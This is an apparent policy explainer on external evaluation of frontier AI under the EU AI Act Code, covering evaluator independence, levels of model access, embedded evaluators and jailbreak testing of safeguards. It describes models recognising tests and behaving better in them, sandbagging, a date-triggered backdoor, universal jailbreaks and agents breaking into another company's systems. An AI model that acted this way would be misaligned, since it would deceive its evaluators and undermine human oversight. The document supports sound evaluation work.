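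The European Commission says the criteria cover whether evaluators have domain expertise and the skills to evaluate systemic risks, and whether they are free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants responded positively to the proposal overall, but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifications to the scoring system and commented in particular on the criteria for financial and management independence. This is unsurprising, since many of them probably worked for organisations that the Office would be scoring. The Office answered at the workshop and in the written report.

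The report sets out the Office's current views, which are not binding and which the Office says may change as the field develops. They will still matter to providers, because the Office also judges whether providers comply with the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office's first formal requests for information, sent to providers on 29 August 2026, included questions about independent external evaluations. A provider that hires an evaluator with a poor score should expect to have to defend the choice.

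A scoring system fits the Code's definition a little awkwardly, because scores come in degrees, but under the definition an evaluator either depends on the provider or doesn't. If the Office added up the marks, an evaluator with highly skilled staff could make up for getting most of its income from the provider, which the Code doesn't allow. A minimum mark for each criterion would avoid this. It is also unclear how much of the system evaluators will see, since the Office says it aims to communicate "(parts of)" it. Keeping some criteria private would make the system harder to game, but it would also make it harder for evaluators to know what to improve.

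The proposal doesn't cover experts whom the European Commission itself appoints under Article 92, according to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules for these experts. The Commission would have to consider shared ownership, governance, management, personnel, resources and contracts, and the experts would have to stay independent throughout their appointment. This list is more concrete than the Code's definition, and a provider could reasonably use it as a checklist when choosing its own evaluator.

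Evaluators can also judge each other's work directly. The AI Office has a Network of Evaluators, which grew out of a December 2024 workshop with more than 70 organisations, according to the European Commission. Its members come from research, business and public bodies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that experts at a later workshop peer-reviewed third-party model evaluations to inform future EU rules on how to conduct them. Peer review can expose a badly designed test whoever paid for it, but it is less likely to reveal that an evaluator left out a test that would have annoyed the provider.

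### Hard cases

#### Evaluators that take the provider's money

The Code rules out financial dependence but doesn't prohibit payment. Appendix 3.5 requires providers to give outside evaluators adequate resources, including budgets for computing and engineering, so no evaluator could satisfy the Code if accepting those resources counted as dependence.

An evaluator's financial independence from a provider depends on how much it would suffer from losing that provider's money. Suppose a testing firm earns €2 million a year, of which €1.2 million comes from one provider. If it lost that contract, it might have to dismiss half its staff, so it depends on the provider. A firm that earns €40 million could lose the same contract with little effect. Larger evaluators are therefore less vulnerable, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn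 that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, or to rely too heavily on regular contracts from one of them.

The terms of payment also affect independence. A bonus for finishing before the launch date gives the evaluator a reason to cut testing short, and a fee that is due only if the model passes would compromise even the richest firm.

#### Free model credits

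METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it can use the companies' products without paying for all the computing power it consumes. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that this arrangement and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

Credits that a provider gives an evaluator for the evaluation itself are harmless, since the Code requires the provider to supply the computing. Credits for the evaluator's other research are closer to a gift, and it is probably sensible to value them at the market price and treat them like cash. An organisation with a budget of €10 million could replace credits worth €100,000 if it lost them, but if the credits were worth €5 million, it would depend on the provider even though no money changes hands. Credits may also be easier to withdraw than a fee, unless a contract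 guarantees them.

METR's openness helps readers to judge its work, and most evaluators disclose less. But disclosure doesn't remove the incentive.

#### Former employees

People who know how to test a frontier model often learned by building one. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so they will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess.

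Having worked for an AI company doesn't by itself make an evaluator dependent on it, but still owning its shares is a bigger problem. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their equity until after a certain period, so an evaluator could lose money if her findings delayed a launch. The Code's definition concerns the dependence of the evaluating body, which may own no shares, so this case comes under its conflict-of-interest policy. The obvious rule is to bar her from evaluating that company's models and let her test its competitors' models, although her shares would then give her an interest in finding faults with them.

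Social ties are harder to regulate. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff. It says its new conflict-of-interest policy balances the skills it needs against potential bias. Such policies could be stricter if the field had more evaluators.

Possible future jobs are even harder to deal with, because the tie doesn't exist yet when the test is done. An evaluator who hopes to work for the provider next year has a reason to go easy on it now, and no disclosure form will show that. A waiting period before such moves would help, but evaluation organizations would be asking their staff to give up some of the best-paid jobs in the industry, probably without much compensation.

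#### Evaluators that need to be let back in

An evaluator that takes no money may still fear losing access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, and the Code gives the same figure as an example of an appropriate period. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment and then got only four business days. An evaluator with more bargaining power would have insisted on more time or refused the job.

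Everyone who tests an unreleased model needs the provider to supply it, so if that counted as operational dependence, no evaluator of these models could be independent. A better test is whether the provider can punish an unwelcome finding. The Code gives evaluators some protection here, because a signatory has to hire an evaluator unless an exemption applies, but it doesn't have to hire the same one again.

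Contracts can help protect an evaluator's independence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the terms that Apollo negotiated with OpenAI for a four-month project. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

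These terms seem to satisfy the Code's condition on control. OpenAI influences which evidence readers see, but not what Apollo concludes from it. The terms don't guarantee Apollo another contract if the first reports are harsh.

Evaluators also rely on the provider's staff to speak openly. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, an evaluator will learn less from employees who think they could be dismissed for talking to it.

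#### Government institutes

AISI gets neither money nor instructions from providers, so it easily meets the criteria for financial and management independence. But like METR, it needs providers to grant it access. If an institute publishes a damning report, the next company may be less willing to cooperate.

Governments also have their own interests. A government may want a provider to build data centres in its country, or want its national champion to look safer than a foreign rival. The Code's definition doesn't cover these interests because it only concerns independence from the signatory. A reader who worries about such motives would do better to compare findings from institutes in several countries.

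Relying on a national institute for an evaluation under Appendix 3.5 is also difficult in practice. AISI chooses what to test according to its own priorities and has no duty to help a company comply with EU law.

### How financial audit deals with the same problem

Companies have paid their own auditors for more than a century. The best-known failure of this arrangement is Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. They add that studies of financial auditing have found that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour, even without outright fraud.

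Accenture is in a similarly uncomfortable position at Anthropic, because it will evaluate the company while another part of its business promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. According to NPR, the companies' press releases didn't address the potential conflict. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic financially, so it would probably meet the first half of the Code's definition. But it has an interest in selling a product that it also evaluates, which is a reason to look closely at the second half and at how strictly Accenture separates the two teams.

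The EU has tightened its rules for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. If one such client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for three years running, the firm must tell the client's audit committee and discuss how to protect its independence. The firm's fees for other services to a client can't exceed 70% of the average audit fees that client pays. The client must change auditors after ten years, with some exceptions. Its shareholders appoint the auditor, rather than the managers whose accounts the auditor will examine.

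These rules would be hard to copy for AI. An evaluator funded only by equal fees from providers would need at least seven clients to keep each one at or below 15% of its fees. The Code's drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind. If there were 15, the evaluator would have to work for nearly half of them, and if there were only 5, it couldn't meet the limit. Ten-year rotation would achieve little because many evaluators have existed for less than ten years. The limit on other services would be much easier to adopt, and is the rule most relevant to Accenture.

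Financial auditors also work to detailed standards, so another accountant can check whether they did the job properly. AI evaluators have much more freedom in how they test a model, so a biased evaluator can choose easy tasks or give up early without breaking any rule. The payment problem is therefore probably worse for AI evaluation than for financial audit.

### Accreditation and the shortage of evaluators

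Under an accreditation scheme, a public body would judge evaluators' independence instead of the provider. It would check each evaluator against set criteria, and providers would choose from the approved list. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position paper for the European think tank Interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) called for such a scheme in March 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code. They wanted the AI Office to oversee a network of evaluators and guarantee their competence, independence and integrity. They hoped providers would then feel safe sharing confidential information with the evaluators.

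They also proposed that the Code require outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They wanted the EU and its member states to help create a market for outside assessment, through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding their own testing institutes. The final Code largely adopted the first proposal, and its example of a search lasts 20 business days, or four weeks. The Code has no accreditation scheme, though the AI Office's scoring system would partly serve the same purpose. A score is weaker than a licence because the Office can change its views and a provider can dispute them.

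Accreditation wouldn't solve the problem of payment, because the provider would still pay the evaluator. Arthur Andersen was a licensed auditor, and the companies it audited paid it. An older arrangement looks more promising. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected boilers, the origin of today's TÜV safety inspectors. The association also insured the boilers, so it presumably lost money if it overlooked a fault. No single owner paid for a favourable result. AI providers could similarly pay into a common fund, although somebody independent would have to run it and assign evaluators to models.

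The usual objection to strict rules is that there aren't enough evaluators. During the drafting, industry representatives opposed mandatory outside assessment, and some wanted it encouraged only where a provider lacked internal expertise and could find qualified outsiders. There is a real shortage, since only a few dozen organisations exist and they specialise in different risks. Strict conditions on former employees or free credits would exclude some of the best.

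Suitable evaluators are scarce, and under the Code a provider that searches in good faith and finds none can go ahead without outside evaluation. If the AI Office sets too strict a standard for independence, more providers could end up in this position. A test by METR, even with its free credits and shared office, is surely better than no test. It therefore makes sense to prohibit only the worst ties, such as fees that depend on the result or a provider's power to edit conclusions, and to handle the others by disclosing them and keeping people with conflicts off the evaluations concerned. The Office could raise the standard as the field grows.

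Soder and Oueslati argue that the shortage is itself a reason for a mandate, because new organisations will enter the market only if they can count on demand. This is plausible, but training people takes time, and a firm founded because of the Code may have only a handful of possible customers. Their argument for public funding is therefore stronger than the one for leaving supply to the market.

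Providers could relieve some of the shortage of outside evaluators by giving them two months' notice. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. A university group can't cancel its teaching at such short notice, and a small non-profit can't keep staff idle in case a company calls.

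## What access testers get

A skilled and independent evaluator can still miss a dangerous ability if the provider gives it too little access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the provider tells them about it, and how long they have. They found that outside evaluators were often limited in all three. Deeper access usually makes a test more reliable, but it also means more could leak.

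### From answers to weights

#### Prompts and answers

The lowest level is black-box access, in which a tester types prompts and reads the answers, as any customer does, but can't see how the model produces them. This works reasonably well for finding jailbreaks, since most attackers have the same access. Little can leak apart from the jailbreaks themselves.

This kind of access works badly for finding out what the model could do without its safeguards. The model may refuse requests, and limits on the number of requests can prevent a tester from making enough attempts for reliable statistics. A tester who gets access only when the product goes on sale will find any danger too late to affect the release.

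Nobody can try every prompt. If a saboteur has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain date, a tester who never types that date won't discover the sabotage.

#### Reasoning text and a version with few safeguards

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Providers often hide this text from customers. A tester who can read it can distinguish a model that can't work out how to break into a server from one that works out the method but refuses to give it, and may also find dangerous reasoning behind a harmless answer. The text isn't always a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, so harmless reasoning is weaker evidence of safety than suspicious reasoning is of a problem.

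A "helpful-only" version of a model is one that the provider hasn't trained to refuse requests. If the public model completes 5 out of 100 break-in tasks and the helpful-only version completes 60, a tester with only the public model would report 5, although a criminal with a good jailbreak might get close to 60. A tester who can also switch the input and output filters on and off can measure how much protection they add.

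Someone could misuse the helpful-only version, and a competitor could train its own model on leaked reasoning text. But the weights stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can close the account if it notices either.

#### Fine-tuning and output probabilities

The next level, grey-box access, gives testers a limited view of the model's internals and lets them fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. It also shows what a thief could do with the model, or what a customer could do if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service.

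Testers may also see the model's output probabilities. A language model builds its answer from short pieces of text called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so a tester can calculate how often the model would give a particular dangerous answer. Without the probabilities, she has to ask the model repeatedly. If it gives that answer once in 10,000 attempts, she needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. However, she can only calculate the probability of wordings she has thought of, and the model may have many other ways to say the same thing.

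Output probabilities can reveal trade secrets. A model scores the possible next tokens by multiplying an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed table, so its lists of scores can vary in only about *h* independent directions, however many prompts a tester sends. The tester can count these directions to learn *h*, the width of the model, which the provider may want to keep from competitors. Records of successful fine-tuning attacks would be more useful to criminals than the model's width.

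#### Activations, gradients and weights

With white-box access, testers can read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. They can also see gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would affect the output. Gradients may help a tester find the date that triggers the saboteur's insecure code without guessing it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes another method, concept erasure, in which testers remove a concept from the model's internal state and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

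This level carries the greatest risk of leaks, because activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even the weights. If the evaluator gets a copy of the weights, the provider can't be sure of getting them back. Tlaie and Farrell therefore distinguish full white-box access from a "de facto" version, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. De facto access would provide most of the benefit with much less risk.

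The evidence for white-box testing comes mostly from models that anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model by January 2026. It is very likely to help with closed models too, but how much is uncertain. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI, which began later that year, may provide some evidence.

### Three proposed levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the kinds of access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Ordinary customers get less than AL1.

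| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers, reasoning text, helpful-only version, versions saved during training, filters on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' responses | AL2 plus activations, gradients and direct access to the filters |
| Information | The model's standing instructions, topics in its training data, its safeguards, brief statements about internal test results | AL1 plus detailed settings and internal test methods | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
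| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

They consider AL1 the minimum for frontier models under the Code and believe companies could provide AL2 today. Companies have already offered most of the parts of AL2. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, with details of the design and known weaknesses. But these parts came from different companies on different occasions, so it is less clear that one company could give a single evaluator all of AL2 shortly before a launch.

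The paper matches AL1 with what the Code calls "best practice" and AL2 with "the state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. AL1 therefore looks too low as a minimum, because Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art techniques for drawing out a model's abilities and gives fine-tuning as an example. Appendix 3.3 also mentions fine-tuning attacks as a way to test safeguards. AL1 includes no fine-tuning, so a provider that relies heavily on its safeguards would probably need to offer more. The paper acknowledges that the Code is open to interpretation and that the access levels don't guarantee compliance.

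### What the Code counts as adequate

Appendix 3.4 lists what a provider must give its evaluation teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to outside evaluators:

- **Access** adequate for the evaluation. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, raw output scores, reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information** suited to the risk and the test method, such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and past results.
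- **Time** to design or adapt the tests, fix errors, run them and analyse the results. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Computing power** for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
- **Staff and engineering support**, partly to find software bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. A provider may rely on an outside evaluator's assurance that it has enough staff.

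The words "as appropriate" are open to interpretation. They don't entitle an evaluator to gradients for a simple set of test questions, but because the Code mentions gradients by name, a provider can't dismiss a request for them as unreasonable.

The provider has to describe in its Model Report the access and resources that outside evaluators received, or arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. The second option seems better for the Office, since an evaluator is more likely than the provider to mention what it asked for and didn't get.

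### How much time evaluators get

According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had at most a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. METR said in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 for a relatively short time, with only simple supporting software, and that it expected more effort to get better performance from the model. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026, which suggests that little had improved. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 days.

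In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and public benchmarks and try some basic attacks. They usually can't design a test for the new model or repeat one that failed. If a bug ruins a two-day run, they lose almost half the working week. Finding no problems in a week is therefore even weaker evidence than usual that the model is secure.

During a longer period, the provider may keep changing the model, so after four weeks the evaluators' version may differ too much from the one that goes on sale. The remedy is to start early and use the last few days to repeat the most important tests on the final version. The Code gives 20 days only as an example. A shorter period could be enough to repeat an automated test on a slightly updated model, but it would be hard to justify for a new flagship model.

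Information can save evaluators some time. For example, if they know which attacks the provider has already tried, they don't have to repeat them. But they need time to read what they get. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated had a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

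Evaluators may also get too little information to interpret their results. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but an evaluator can't judge from it whether the internal tests were any good.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as a company with an implausible name or a password that is too easy to find.

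Suppose a model would deceive users in 5% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. The tester will see deception in only 0.05 × (1 − 0.8) = 1% of tests. She can't correct this figure unless she knows how often the model recognised her tests. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which is known as sandbagging. Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that minimise this risk.

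In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests. They showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each one was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test transcript the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably better at this.

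This measurement shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result. Evidence that they do comes from Apollo Research's joint work with OpenAI, which showed how awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo had also raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being tested.

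Testers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. Its reasoning text helps if it writes that the scenario looks like a test, but it may recognise one without writing so. A tester with white-box access could do two things that a black-box tester can't. She could try to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether it then behaves worse, and she could examine records of the model doing real work inside the company.

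### Access after release

Under Measure 3.5, outside evaluators get free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its reasoning text, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The provider must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators, and can set stricter criteria and security measures for the version with the fewest safeguards. It can give access through its own servers, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights.

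This is close to the model access in AL1. The measure doesn't mention fine-tuning or activations, or give evaluators data about how customers use the model. Digital Magazin reported that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that analysing actual use can be part of monitoring after release. For now, the provider will mostly do that analysis alone.

Evaluators also need some protection from monitoring by the provider, because their prompts pass through its servers. Signatories may access, store or analyse the evaluation results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. They may not train their models on the inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

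The ban on training protects the tests as well as the evaluators. A model trained on a set of test questions may score well on them without being any safer, and the evaluator would then have to write new ones. The provider can still study the results to reduce risk, but it could, for example, write a filter rule that blocks the exact jailbreaks in the test but not close variants. Evaluators would be wise to keep some variants for a later test.

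### Deep access without handing over the weights

**Remote access** lets the evaluator send instructions to the provider's servers, which run the analysis and return the results. The weights never leave the provider. The results can still leak information, as output probabilities do, and the evaluator has to trust that the servers are running the right model.

**On-site work** keeps sensitive material in the provider's building, where the provider can screen and escort visitors and restrict documents to a reading room. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered this the preferred format but not yet feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to use it. On-site work is hard for small organisations, which have to send staff away for weeks, and visitors may still remember sensitive material after they leave.

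AI companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to their rivals. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Observers might also discourage staff from speaking openly. The second measure seems more reasonable, but METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the rule would have to apply to individuals, not whole organisations.

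**Provider hardware**, such as a company laptop, lets the provider control which systems the evaluator can reach, record what she does and cut off access when the work ends. But the provider could also see her private notes about it in those records, and it couldn't tell from them if she had photographed the screen.

**Secure enclaves** are isolated parts of a computer that protect data even from the machine's owner. The provider and the evaluator both send encrypted material, and the computer decrypts it only inside the enclave. A signed fingerprint of the software lets each side check that the agreed program is running. In principle, the evaluator never sees the weights, the provider never sees the test questions, and only the agreed results come out.

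Enclaves suit a fixed set of questions better than red-teaming, where testers change their plan after every answer. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties have to be online at the same time. Privacy tools of this kind also still need to become more efficient for very large computations. Enclaves also don't check whether an agreed result reveals too much.

Ordinary precautions can reduce the remaining risks. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically, access to only the information each person needs, records of every file opened, and confidentiality agreements. They also suggest that the provider appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation, to save other employees' time. None of these measures is specific to AI, which supports their view that companies could give deeper access now.

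### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside the provider for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. They can follow a model through training and examine how the provider itself uses it, neither of which they could do in a test just before release.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to independent external auditors or evaluators.

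#### Anthropic

Anthropic first named Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture would have trouble meeting that condition because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since their December 2025 partnership.

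On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six METR staff got company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

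UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators. METR was the only one in the top tier in October, while SecureBio was among those in the lowest, which covers narrow reviews. A tiered system makes sense, since someone who tests a model's knowledge of viruses doesn't need to read the company's messages, but Anthropic decides who belongs in each tier.

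The first published result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR itself still had some doubts after seeing the removed evidence, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

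#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its pilot with four evaluators on 16 November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment and a procedure for discussions with employees. According to ITPro, OpenAI said that, depending on the assessment, assessors would get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

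The pilot gives evaluators much more time than they usually get before a release. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review, which the two organisations plan to follow with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027. METR can examine saved versions of the model, its behaviour during training, and monitoring records, but only from one large training run.

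This is still much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

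The restrictions matter because employees can tell evaluators about problems the evaluators hadn't thought to look for. Zvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. The pilot could still produce good research on the questions it covers. Judging by the published terms, METR's access at Anthropic is much closer than the pilot to what both chief executives promised.

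#### The AI Office's workshop

The Code doesn't mention embedded evaluation. On 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to propose ways to conduct it, ahead of an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission says the Office will select participants based on their proposals and send them a consolidated document to comment on before the workshop.

One question is whether evaluators should have access to training data, models used only inside the company, and records of internal use and incidents, and whether they should be told about new training methods in advance. Other questions are whether evaluators should stay continuously or visit periodically, how they could widen an investigation once it has started, and who would settle disputes about its scope. The Office may also discuss rotating individual evaluators and requiring a waiting period between jobs.

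The workshop won't create a legal duty, but the Code requires state-of-the-art model evaluations, and that standard rises as methods improve. If the Office concludes that evaluators can't properly assess some risks from outside, it could start to expect embedded evaluation for those risks without any change to the Code.

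## Testing the safeguards against misuse

In a safeguard test, testers act as attackers, try to get harmful help from a model, and record how hard it was. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, describes a five-step procedure for developers. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists those safeguards, gathers evidence that they are good enough, plans how to reassess them, and decides whether the evidence and the plan justify relying on them. AISI also recommends that third parties either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

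### One test from start to finish

Suppose a provider's usage policy forbids customers from using its model to write ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Testing the model can't show whether customers follow this rule. AISI recommends turning such rules into requirements for the safeguards. In this case, the safeguards must prevent users from getting the model's help with writing ransomware.

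The requirement should also specify the type of attacker, since no safeguard stops everybody. This provider might assume a criminal who can program a little, has ordinary paid accounts, and will spend three months and €10,000. Safeguards that stop this criminal could still fail against an intelligence service with a hundred staff. The provider should write down its other assumptions, for instance that the attacker hasn't stolen the model's weights. AISI's principles don't cover protection against theft.

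Next, the provider lists its safeguards. AISI distinguishes three kinds. System safeguards stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep dangerous people from accessing the model, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as attacks change.

A frontier model can have many layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these:

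- OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests.
- In higher-risk uses, classifiers (small programs that sort content into categories) watch the model's internal activations as it writes. If an answer seems about to turn harmful, the system pauses it while a separate check decides whether to block it.
- A fast classifier picks out conversations about risky biology or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then reads them and blocks high-risk answers.
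- OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly cause concern, and can restrict or ban them.

Before the attacks begin, the provider and the testers should agree on what counts as failure. A general explanation of how ransomware works wouldn't count, because encyclopedias already include one. They might define a serious failure as a universal jailbreak (a single attack that works across many harmful requests) that gets usable answers to at least eight out of ten requests the testers didn't use to develop it.

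If the criteria for severity aren't set before testing, the provider will be tempted to dismiss the testers' findings as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, so one company's top-severity finding may hardly interest another. Both work for organisations that do AI safety research, and Gleave's, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, so they have a stake in how companies treat such findings. But publishing the criteria, as they propose, would take very little effort. Anthropic has already published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

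The testers then attack each layer separately and the system as a whole. Suppose the model's refusals stop 90% of attacks and a filter stops 95%. If the two fail independently, 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of attacks get through. If every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the model's refusals, 5% get through, ten times as many. A test of the whole system measures the actual rate, but the provider needs the separate tests to see whether its layers share a weakness. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make shared weaknesses less likely.

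As under Appendix 3.3 of the Code, the more the provider relies on its safeguards, the longer this stage should last.

When testers get past the safeguards, the provider fixes the weakness and the testers try again. Blocking the exact attack may take only an afternoon, but a close variant could still work. A good retest includes variants the provider hasn't seen and old jailbreaks that earlier fixes stopped. It also includes harmless requests, because a crude fix might stop legitimate users, such as a hospital's security staff, from getting help.

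Finally, the provider explains why it believes the safeguards meet the requirement and will keep meeting it. AISI suggests asking third parties to critique this justification and publishing a version without the sensitive details. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* accompanies a worked example written as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The argument needs regular updates because a jailbreak discovered after launch can invalidate it.

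### What testers measure

#### Share of attacks that succeed

The simplest measure is the share of attacks that get harmful help, but it depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of adversarial prompts about cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0%. The comparison overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had other models write the prompts to beat its earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra can't have done well just by learning that model's patterns of attack.

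The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in sampling prompts of this kind, not for other kinds of attack. The test also covered only the model's own refusals, so an attacker would face more obstacles in practice. Those other safeguards matter a lot, because a refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. With an 8.5% chance of success per attempt, an attacker would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts.

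#### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it, so AISI measures how long its experts need to find one. In December 2025, AISI reported on two leading systems, released six months apart, that it had tested for biological misuse. The experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older system, using a publicly known weakness. For the newer system, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

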